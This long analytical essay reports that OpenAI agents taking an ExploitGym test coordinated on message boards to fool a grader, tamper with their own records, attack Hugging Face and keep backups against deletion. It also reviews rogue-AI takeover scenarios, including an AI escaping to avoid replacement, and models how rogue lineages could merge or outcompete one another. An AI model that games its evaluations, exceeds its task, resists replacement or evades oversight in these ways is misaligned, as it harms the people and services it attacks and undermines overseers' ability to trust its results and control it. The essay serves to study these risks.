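| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits to DseWiki, then stop almost completely |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use crashes the internal service, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the board |
| 8 July | Agents taking security tests start a new board |
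| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model use material that earlier agents left behind |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes a count of 18,000 posts on the wiki. The posts appeared under 3,700 different self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, so agents left answers for others who would need them. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

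Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed. Researchers think the agents behind these later finds were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). If so, agents began pooling their efforts at least twice, though similar training by OpenAI may explain both cases.

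The July agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each was assigned a different program and had to use a specified flaw in it to retrieve a secret code, though some of these tasks were impossible. Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to get the codes without using the flaws, but they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's grader didn't read transcripts, so the codes from the first few hours would have passed.

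### How the agents divided the work

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board with a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the first request, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It took the name PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that an agent with more budget could take over the research.

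PHASEONE[big] then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs under attack with easier ones, while others worked on altering their own records or tampering with the grading. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But PHASEONE[big] was never in sole charge. Its share of all assignments was close to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face.

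The attack shows how quickly the agents could change direction. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server, and within hours hundreds had dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in the test never used the board.

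Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Most therefore seem to have expected joining to help with their own task.

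These classifications call for some caution because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

### Agents that gave up their own chance of success

The grader started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. To learn more about the grader, some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board once grading began. A mistake could make the agent fail its task, and the report would come too late to help it. PHASEONE[big] had other agents recruit volunteers, usually ones with little budget left. One volunteer's program revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

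Other experiments were riskier. Some volunteers tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If no easier version loaded, they would almost certainly fail. Another agent agreed to test whether it could force its own machine to reset, and never posted again. The others warned against repeating the test.

Many volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they thought they had already lost. An agent that had seen its secret code believed the grader would fail it whatever it did next. One such agent still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run, reasoning that its own prospects might be "already near zero".

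The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that some agents believed they were making a real sacrifice. His example is an agent that was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that the information would be valuable to many others. Even this agent thought an earlier mistake had lowered its chances. It also tried to delay by two hours and gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the test.

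The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program minutes before submitting. It estimated that the program had more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's result, and it saw little benefit in taking that risk.

### Vetoes, broken holds and a refusal

Agents made rules for files and machines that only one agent could safely change at a time. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first complied.

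The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a hold, and suspected that a reckless or malicious agent was responsible. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

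At least one agent considered the attack malicious and refused to join for that reason. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but usually took part anyway. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues describe nothing among OpenAI's agents like the sabotage among the three Claude instances that had conflicting jobs on one server. The disputes on OpenAI's board were mostly about who could change a shared file or machine, and rarely about who could have an answer.

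### Why they helped each other

An agent that shares an answer still has it. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of discovering a method that works for everyone. If they share their discoveries, each agent's chance of getting the method rises from 1% to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), because one discovery is enough for all of them. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the competition coefficient α would be negative, since each extra agent makes the others more likely to succeed.

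This explains why sharing didn't harm the agents that shared, but not why so many contributed. An agent could have read the board and given nothing back, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents mostly gave information away, with few explicit trades in which one agent offered help only if another helped in return.

Many agents seem to have turned to the board because they could not finish their tasks alone. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part.

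The agents may also have cooperated because most were copies of one model. About 95% ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing a model probably made communication easier, because agents often understood short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. But identical weights can't be enough for cooperation, because the Claude instances that fought each other had them too. They don't seem to be necessary either, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined the same board. The agents' aims mattered more. Those on the board had different tasks but wanted to fool the same grader, and one agent's success did not prevent another's, whereas each of the Claude instances wanted the same program in a different language.

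Training also contributed to the agents' cooperation. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. During training, some agents improvised other channels when that tool was unavailable, and training rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply.

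It's unclear how much of the cooperation came from this training. The best test would compare the model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained to collaborate, but no such comparison is public. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it themselves.

Another company's model has behaved similarly. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files for later agents on a shared public page. Agents can therefore cooperate without OpenAI's particular training, although Anthropic may also have trained its model to work with other agents.

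The evidence suggests that cooperation was worthwhile because the agents had compatible aims and could share information freely, and that training made them quicker to look for each other and more willing to help. Without that training, an agent might have read the board but contributed less.

### What a later model inherited

Dwarkesh describes the agents on the internal boards as three successive civilisations. They were less unified than the word implies, but separating the three populations is useful because knowledge passed between them in two different ways.

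When OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, its incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the messages were. Agents built another board two days later. The research model they ran on had been learning while the first board existed, so it may have kept the habit of looking for such channels after the messages were gone. Willison suggests that training may also have taught the model where to look, which might explain how so many agents found the same obscure German wiki, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

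Through the second board, agents passed on knowledge without training a model or copying weights. On 19 July, agents running a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, found material that earlier agents had stored. They used it to regain administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues also found that later agents had rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signed messages. The small models in Anthropic's tests had used notes from earlier copies of themselves, but here a newer and more capable model used an older one's work.

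The agents of 19 July probably aren't part of the earlier agents' lineage. OpenAI launched them for its own purposes and would have done so even if the board had been empty. They used what they found for their own tasks, not to produce more of the earlier agents. Biologists would call this ecological inheritance, as when a beaver moves into a dam built by an unrelated beaver and benefits from the work without being its descendant.

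The answer would be different if the record had passed on a goal as well as methods, as the text files of an agent like OpenClaw can. PHASEONE[big] is a borderline case, because it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and took over that agent's unfinished projects. But both agents had received the task from OpenAI, not from each other.

A shared record could affect competition even between separate lineages. If any agent can read it, a lineage that finds a cheaper way to operate will soon lose its advantage as rivals copy it. Evenly matched rivals take a long time to displace each other, so open records might keep several lineages going for longer. A private record would help its owner to win.

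Defenders can target the agents' record of messages as well as the agents themselves. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The backups on DseWiki show that agents may prepare for this. The return of the internal board on 8 July shows that deleting messages is not enough if a model has already learned to communicate this way.

### What would turn helpers into rivals

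OpenAI set the agents' tasks and paid their costs, and each agent had its own budget, which no other agent could take. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining agents would cooperate when they have to divide a scarce income.

Two lineages would gain more by exchanging test answers than by exchanging lists of vulnerable servers. Suppose each knows the answers to 100 test questions, with no overlap. If they exchange answers, each knows 200. Now suppose each knows of 100 vulnerable servers, again with no overlap, and the two can't share a server. If they exchange lists, they will compete for all 200 and get 100 each on average, the same as without the exchange. They might still trade if some servers suited one lineage better than the other, but neither has a reason to give its list away.

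Information can also lose value as more agents use it. One agent in the Hugging Face attack considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the records it wanted. It worried that posting the method would attract a swarm of other agents and lead someone to fix the weakness. This is the closest the reports come to describing competition over knowledge. Fraud methods would often have the same problem, since a bank is more likely to notice a trick if a thousand agents use it than if ten do.

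When an agent at OpenAI ended its run to help others, OpenAI did not launch fewer similar agents afterwards. If agents had to pay for their own copies, each such loss could leave fewer willing volunteers. The main board's busiest period lasted less than four days, which was too short to show whether agents that took without giving would gradually replace the rest.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964 when self-sacrifice can spread despite this cost. His condition is

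rb > c

Here c is the cost to the individual making the sacrifice, b is the benefit to the recipients, and r measures how closely they are related. Suppose an instance gives up its server so that other instances can learn how to capture three more. The cost is one running copy and the benefit is three. If they are all exact copies with the same goals, r is 1 and the lineage gains, but if the recipients belong to an unrelated lineage, r is 0 and the first instance's lineage loses a server.

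The instances of a rogue lineage could therefore have good reason to treat each other as the agents on OpenAI's board did, sharing what they learned, with some accepting losses for the rest. They would have reason to share with another lineage only what they could not use up or could trade for something of equal value.

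## A published scenario with a million rogue AIs

OpenAI paid for its agents' compute, so the agents on its message boards never had to fund themselves from a shared economy. Forecasters have imagined agents that do. One unusually detailed scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), describes a world with more than a million rogue AIs.

The story branches off in mid-2026 from AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months and builds a series of increasingly strong models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Everything in the story is an assumption or follows from one, so it isn't evidence of how rogue agents behave, but it is still useful because Ånestrand gives numbers and reasons that others can check.

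### From the first rogues to 1.7 million

In the scenario, a model that can copy itself between cloud servers without human help appears in early 2026. About six months later, a developer releases a model capable enough to do this as open source. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others set it loose on purpose, usually with some cryptocurrency to start with.

Much of the scenario depends on that release. A commenter on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation*, another story with many rogue AIs, suggests that OpenBrain could prevent it by having its own AIs test whether open models can be fine-tuned for work on bioweapons, then pressing for laws that require such tests before publication.

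By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running. About 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous aims such as spreading a message, and 3% want to cause destruction. Most of the money-earners send part of their income to the people who deployed them. Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any longer. If their owners could shut them down, they would be closer to ordinary criminal software.

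The population reaches about 1 million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. It doubles about every month and a half between November and April, but at the pace from April to midyear, doubling would take three or four months. A logistic curve through the three counts levels off at about 2 million, or between 1.8 and 2.6 million depending on the exact months. Three points can't test a curve with three adjustable numbers, but the calculation shows roughly what carrying capacity the scenario implies.

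### What sets the ceiling

Ånestrand calls the ceiling "saturation", the point at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult, and estimates it in an accompanying analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast". In a reply on LessWrong, Ånestrand explains that the ceiling is fairly low partly because Agent-2 is too large a model for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most". In the capacity formula, this is a limit on hardware.

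AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100 GPUs in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The table compares the number of AI instances in the story with that stock, assuming each instance uses one H100. It also shows the cost of running the instances for a year at three hourly prices from the earlier estimates. The highest price is for an H100, and the lowest is for an agent that shares a cheaper GPU with three others.

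| Date | Instances | Share of forecast compute | Yearly cost at $3.39 | Yearly cost at $1.60 | Yearly cost at $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 100,000 | 0.25% | $3 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| April 2027 | 1 million | 1.7% | $30 billion | $14 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | 2.5% | $50 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion |

On these figures, hardware would stop the population at 1.7 million only if rogue agents could reach just a small part of the hardware that exists. That is quite possible, because a few companies own much of it. Google alone has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*.

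Money looks like the harder limit. At the H100 price, 1.7 million instances would cost nearly three times what victims reported losing to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. That many instances would be more plausible if agents share GPUs, steal them, or earn a lot from honest work. In the story, Agent-2 is about as good as a human at many tasks, and some countries welcome rogue AIs as workers. But OpenBrain releases Agent-2 to the public in April 2027, so rogues would then compete with legal sellers of the same labour.

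A very large model might limit the number of separate lineages more than the number of instances, because a small lineage couldn't afford to start. Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest models of late 2025 probably had several trillion parameters and needed systems with several terabytes of fast memory to run efficiently. A four-terabyte model would fill 50 H100s, which cost about $170 an hour to rent however many instances share them. Each instance would cost 34 cents an hour if 500 could share the GPUs but $34 if only five could, so the rent would create another Allee threshold.

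Before Ånestrand, the evaluation group METR analysed how rogue agents could acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR thought the agents might scale to millions of human-equivalents, a figure of similar size to Ånestrand's. But a human-equivalent is a measure of work, so one fast agent could count as several.

### Why most of the rogues seek money

Ånestrand gives two reasons why money-earners dominate. The people who deploy them provide starting funds, and an agent that cares only about money can multiply more efficiently than one that spends its resources on something else. The second reason, the only one about growth, is reasonable up to a point, since income an agent spends on propaganda can't pay for another copy.

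But judging by the story's numbers, outside funding can matter more. Agents backed by a government don't need to be good at earning, and the cyberwarfare group grows from 20% of the population to 25% after the United States and China deploy Agent-2 in early 2027. If it still has that share when the total reaches 1 million, it has grown 12.5-fold since November, while all the other groups together have grown about 9.4-fold.

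Selection should also favor independent agents among the money-earners. If independent agents grew by 50% a month and agents that pay their owners grew by 40%, then starting from equal numbers, the independent agents would outnumber the others by more than two to one after a year. So the agents that pay their owners, which make up most of the money-earners in November 2026, would gradually become a minority unless people kept deploying new ones.

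Destructive agents stay rare because most enforcement targets them. They never disappear, because other agents keep turning destructive after jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) or careless fine-tuning. Geneticists call this pattern mutation-selection balance. A harmful mutation's share of the population settles at roughly the rate at which it arises divided by the strength of selection against it. If defenders removed an extra 30% of destructive agents each month, about 0.9% of the others would have to turn destructive each month to keep the destructive share at 3%. In a population of 100,000, that would be nearly 900 agents a month, which seems like a lot, though the number would be lower if enforcement were weaker.

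### A leaked model and the agents it replaces

In Ånestrand's scenario, Agent-2 leaks in two ways. The US government lets Agent-2 operate autonomously for cyberwarfare, and some instances rent computers from cloud providers. One provider notices large purchases in cryptocurrency and very heavy use of memory. Reporting this would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or an employee, copies the weights and sells access to the model on the dark web. Other people jailbreak a few instances and persuade them to hand over their weights.

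This is one of the stronger parts of the scenario. It also affects competition, because a lineage of rogue AIs that depends on dishonest providers may not be able to keep a better model to itself for long. Whoever owns a rented computer can usually copy what runs on it.

Agent-2 is widely available within a month of its deployment, and it then "quickly" replaces most of the existing rogues. The argument for this last step is weaker, because the replacement could happen in three ways with very different results.

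To go from 10% of the population to 90% in a month by outcompeting its rivals, Agent-2 would need the ratio of its instances to theirs to double about every five days. The scenario's total population takes about a month and a half to double. Agent-2 would also have to earn enough extra to cover the cost of running a very large model.

Another possibility is that the older agents are outnumbered. Even if all 100,000 of November's instances kept running, they would make up only a tenth of the million in April. Older agents with small models could survive on household devices that Agent-2 can't use.

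Agent-2 could spread most quickly through upgrades, in which existing agents keep their goals and text files but switch to Agent-2 as their model. Agents like OpenClaw could do this in minutes if they could buy access. Every lineage that upgraded would survive with its old goals and rivalries, although the change would look like a selective sweep from the outside. A month is a plausible time for upgrades to spread but a much less plausible time for competition to produce the same result, so the sweep in the story is little evidence of whether one set of goals would win.

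### A settlement in space

In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model. It escapes, copies itself widely and begins to develop Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence, Consensus-1, and introducing secure chips that deny rogue AIs compute. Agent-5 has fewer resources than its opponents, but both sides risk destruction if they fight, so it negotiates and receives territory in space. The weaker rogues have no part in this deal. A comment on *A possible future decentralized AGI proliferation* describes what happens to them as Agent-4 taking over the world of rogues.

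Fear of mutual destruction gives both sides a motive to make a deal, but doesn't explain why either would keep it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, covers that problem in more detail. In it, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, then combines with China's leading AI in something like a corporate merger. Neither betrays the other because neither can seize power alone. They later divide space with Elara-3, an AI aligned with the United States. China's AI gets 50%, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each. At first, governments enforce the accompanying arms-control treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Later, the three AIs rely on a new AI they designed together, also called Consensus-1.

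The two endings don't support each other as much as their similarity suggests. The later scenario's author admits to taking the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and Ånestrand's story also derives from AI 2027. The same author tried other endings, which ran into problems, and chose the one in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that the two misaligned AIs would have to prove their strength to bargain, while hiding the weapons that gave them that strength. The reader also asks why other countries would sign the treaty without knowing how it would be enforced.

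In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, questions an earlier step, the scenario's implicit assumption that the leading AI quickly gains godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If weaker agents and defenders improved too, Agent-5 would have less bargaining power and might have to deal with other rogues as well as governments. The settlement is therefore mostly an assumption, and the least well supported of the story's three main mechanisms.

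### One rogue or many in other stories

Ånestrand's story starts with many rogue AIs, and one later becomes dominant. Four earlier stories that inspired it mostly have a single rogue AI throughout.

In three stories about AIs that escape human control, none of the escaped AIs meets a serious rival. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed and works with the copy of itself still inside the company that developed it. It releases engineered pathogens, then offers the survivors vaccines in exchange for surrender. In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux kernel and uses them to train a stronger version of itself. In Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, a company announces that its strongest AI has escaped, and within days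 the AI contacts the US president with demands.

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* is the exception. Several weak agents leak onto the internet and spread like an early computer worm. Countries respond by closing off their networks and nationalising compute. The rogues are only one of many forces that change society. Superintelligence also takes longer in this story because data and compute are scarce.

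The number of rogues seems to follow from what each author assumes about timing. If the first AI to escape is also the strongest and improves within weeks, no competitor has time to appear. Many lineages, and defences against them, have time to develop if weak agents escape years before strong ones. The AI Futures Project's later scenario has several powerful AIs because three American companies are only a month apart, so the number of strong competitors there depends on how close the race between laboratories is. Each author chose these conditions as starting assumptions, so counting the stories on each side wouldn't show which outcome is more likely.

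### The forecast against 2026

The story's first deadline has passed, and its population forecast was wrong. Nobody has documented even one self-supporting population, let alone one of 100,000 instances. Such a population is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because in the story governments hurriedly assemble teams to hunt the rogues, and some 3,000 destructive instances attack targets such as power grids and ports.

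The scenario's forecast of what models could do was much more accurate. A month before Ånestrand published, the best model that Black and colleagues tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given ten attempts, it had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of 20 families of replication tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up agents that would keep running. In simplified tests during 2026, close to the date in the scenario, open-weight models broke into computers and copied themselves.

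Copying was evidently only one obstacle. An agent also has to earn more than it costs, and even the best may not have done so in freelance work until 2026. It's also possible that few people wanted to give an agent money and release it. Ånestrand assumes that many would, but nothing that happened in 2026 suggests they did.

Some of the story's smaller details are close to what has happened. In the story, rogue AIs gather in online communities to improve themselves, and OpenAI's agents built something similar on their message boards. The cryptomining agent reported in October 2026 recruits other agents, much as the story's "Black Box" marketplace hires them, but people may well control the cryptomining agent.

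The missed date casts more doubt on when the mechanisms would start than on the mechanisms themselves. In the story, the number of rogues grows from the first few to 100,000 in only four or five months, so the same growth could still happen in 2027 if an agent learned to earn enough to cover its costs. The theft of Agent-2, the sweep that follows and the settlement are all set in 2027 or later. The sweep would be the most informative of these to watch for, because investigators could see whether the agents that switched models kept their old goals.

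## Whether rivals would merge, and whether one lineage would win

Many rogue lineages could become one if a single lineage outgrew the others, as in the sweep in Ånestrand's scenario, or if rivals combined, as in the settlement. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued about both possibilities for years before Ånestrand wrote the scenario, mostly with far more capable AIs in mind than today's.

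### What would count as a single winner

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory, including taxation.

In the middle case estimated earlier, all rogue agents together run about 66,000 instances on 1.3% of the suitable GPUs. A lineage that eliminated every rival in that market would be a very large criminal operation, but it would not be a singleton, because governments and companies could still threaten it.

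A singleton can include more than one lineage. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a population whose members have all come to share the same values, and a moral code whose followers favour each other until everyone adopts it. Rival lineages might also qualify if they were bound by a treaty that none of them could break. Mirai's variants shared code but weren't a singleton, because rival operators controlled them.

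Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One reason is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international organisations. Another is that an agency with a big enough lead in AI could stop others from catching up. Bostrom also names forces that work against a singleton, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder. But the trend in human societies took thousands of years, so it is weak evidence of whether rogue agents would unite within a few years.

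### Why software might merge where companies would trade

Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared the two. Trade requires bargaining and a way to enforce contracts, and some worthwhile deals never happen because each side hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, since the people in a larger firm have interests of their own. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third AI to pursue what both want.

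Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) describes this as combining utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

U₁ and U₂ are the original functions, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the two sides agree to give U₁.

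Equal weights can give unequal results. Suppose an hour on a GPU produces either one unit of what lineage 1 wants or two units of what lineage 2 wants. With w at 0.5, the merged agent scores 0.5 for an hour spent on the first goal and 1 for an hour on the second. It would spend every hour on the second, and lineage 1 would get nothing. Lineage 1 should probably ask for a fixed share of the GPUs instead.

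Today's agents have no explicit utility function to combine. Their aims come from training, instructions and, for agents like OpenClaw, text files. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that AI systems have lasting drives, and cites Eric Drexler's observation that many "systems" are loose groups of models started for short tasks. If he is right, there may be little to merge. His doubt seems too strong for the agents on OpenAI's boards, some of which pursued the same aim for days, though the aim came from OpenAI's test. Agents like OpenClaw could merge crudely by agreeing on one file of goals for all their instances to use.

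Dai (2019) also argues, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that shared goals would remove a limit on company size. In Dai's account, companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, as workers hide information and managers expand their departments beyond what the company needs. Copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, would have the same values. A company staffed by them could keep growing because it could trust any worker to tell the truth. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency alone, why one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy.

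The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that large organisations also struggle because their plans are too big to communicate, a problem that shared values don't fix. A single owner might also lose the information that comes from watching competing firms succeed and fail. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts, so the owner could close the ones that lost money. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were probably the larger problem.

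Experiments with AI agents support part of Shah's objection. In the two-server game, nine agents with the same model and the same aim nearly all chose one server and left the other idle. Size should still help a rogue lineage in some ways. If finding a new way into servers takes $100,000 of compute, the cost per instance is $1,000 for a lineage of 100 instances and $10 for a lineage of 10,000. A merger would spread such costs over more instances, if the two sides could trust each other long enough to complete it.

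### What each side would have to check

Before giving up its independence, each side would want to know that the new agent has the agreed goals, that the other side has contributed everything it promised, and that the old agents have shut down.

A model's goals are hard to check because nobody can yet read them reliably from its weights. Tests of behaviour can miss a response that appears only after a hidden trigger. Text files are easier to inspect, but a model doesn't always follow the file it reads.

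Contributions are somewhat easier. If each side moved 50 GPUs to the new agent five at a time, a side that got cheated early would lose five instead of 50. Each side could also check that the other's machines exist by giving them a timed calculation. Neither method would reveal machines that the other side had never mentioned.

It may be impossible to prove that a lineage has shut down, as the supposed end of Zeus showed. A hidden copy costs almost nothing to store and can wait until the merger is over. Without hardware, though, it would have to start again against a lineage with the combined resources of both, so undeclared GPUs and money are more dangerous than undeclared weights.

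Another obstacle, from Dai's post on merging, is that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. A rogue agent that pays a company for its model is in effect the first kind, because the company can close its account. A partner would give up its independence to join something an outsider could switch off. Rogue agents that run open-weight models on their own machines don't depend on a company in this way.

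### When merging beats fighting

Suppose two equally strong agents contest resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 30. Each has a 50% chance of winning the remaining 70, so each expects 35 from fighting, compared with 50 from an equal merger.

The merger looks worse if one side might betray the other. If betrayal leaves the victim with nothing, and an agent thinks its partner will betray it with probability p, merging is worth 50(1 − p). This exceeds 35 only if p is below 30%.

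Now suppose one agent has a 90% chance of winning. It expects 63 from a fight, and its opponent expects 7. Each gains from any share larger than what it expects from a fight, so both gain if the stronger agent gets between 63 and 93. The theory doesn't determine where in this range they would settle. The table compares two natural choices.

| | Equal rivals | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
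| Chance of winning a fight | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Expected from fighting | 35 | 63 | 7 |
| Share if they divide the 30 saved equally | 50 | 78 | 22 |
| Betrayal risk at which merging stops paying | 30% | 19% | 68% |
| Share in proportion to chances of winning | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Betrayal risk at which merging stops paying | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An equal split of the resources saved by not fighting favors the weaker side and gives the stronger side less reason to risk a merger. If each side's share of the total instead matches its chance of winning a fight, both can tolerate the same risk of betrayal, whatever the odds. That risk equals the fraction of resources a fight would destroy. If a fight would destroy only 2%, neither side should merge unless it is at least 98% sure the other will not betray it.

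Rivals should therefore merge mainly when fighting would do them serious harm. Deleting a competing miner from a server involves almost no effort or risk, which may be one reason why Pacha and Rocke fought for nearly two years. A fight between two large lineages could crash thousands of machines and alert defenders to both, so they would have much more to gain from a deal. The Claude instances that settled their conflict by tournament had a different reason for settling, since losing the contest didn't deprive them of anything they needed.

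Disagreement about who would win can also prevent a merger. If each of the equal rivals believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 52.5 from fighting, so no division of 100 satisfies both. In this example, a deal is impossible when the two estimates add up to more than about 143%. The rivals could correct their estimates by showing each other what they have, but an agent that reveals a secret way into servers may lose the advantage it was trying to prove.

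A promise not to betray gives little assurance by itself, because the betrayer ends up with 100 instead of 50. In an ordinary truce, this temptation lasts as long as both sides exist. A completed merger removes it, since the new agent has no partner to rob. Most of the danger comes during the transfer, which is why the checks matter so much.

Ten lineages would need nine mergers to become one. If each merger had an independent 70% chance of succeeding, all nine would succeed only 4% of the time. Mergers therefore seem more likely to reduce the number of large rivals than to leave only one.

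### Outgrowing the others

A lineage could also win without a deal by growing faster for long enough. If lineages 1 and 2 grow at rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their shares at time t is

x₁(t)/x₂(t) = (x₁(0)/x₂(0)) × e^(st)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two lineages' shares, and s is r₁ − r₂, the difference in their growth rates. A shared ceiling doesn't change the result if it slows both lineages equally. In a full market, s depends mostly on which lineage can still grow on less income, as in Tilman's rule.

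A lineage with a 1% share starts at a ratio of 1 to 99, so it reaches half when e^(st) equals 99, where s is its weekly advantage and t is the number of weeks. With an advantage of 5% a week, this takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 weeks. Getting from half to 99% takes another 92 weeks, for a total of just over three and a half years.

A better model might well appear before then. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, assumes in recent modelling that major releases arrive about every six months. After 26 weeks, the lineage in the example would have less than 4% of the population. The last column of the table shows what happens if a new lineage enters at 1% then and every 26 weeks afterwards, each with the same advantage over its predecessor.

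| Advantage per week | Weeks from 1% to half, with no newcomers | Highest share any lineage reaches, with newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 46% |
| 10% | 46 | 65% |
| 20% | 23 | 87% |

At 5% a week, no lineage ever holds a majority. At 20%, each nearly takes over before the next displaces it, so one lineage is dominant at almost any time, but none stays dominant for long. A 1% starting share is generous, and newcomers that started smaller would take longer to displace the leader.

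The leader could also avoid being displaced by upgrading to the new model, as older agents might have done in Ånestrand's scenario. New releases would therefore mainly threaten lineages tied to old weights or small machines. A lineage that could always upgrade might keep its lead through many generations of models.

Bostrom's route to a singleton is a decisive technological lead, which requires more than a constant advantage. If the lineage used its growing resources to improve itself, its advantage, s, would rise. If s started at 5% a week and doubled every 13 weeks, the lineage would grow from 1% to half in about 33 weeks, instead of the 92 it would take at a constant 5%. This assumes the smaller lineages couldn't copy the improvements, which is hard to ensure when the improvements are text.

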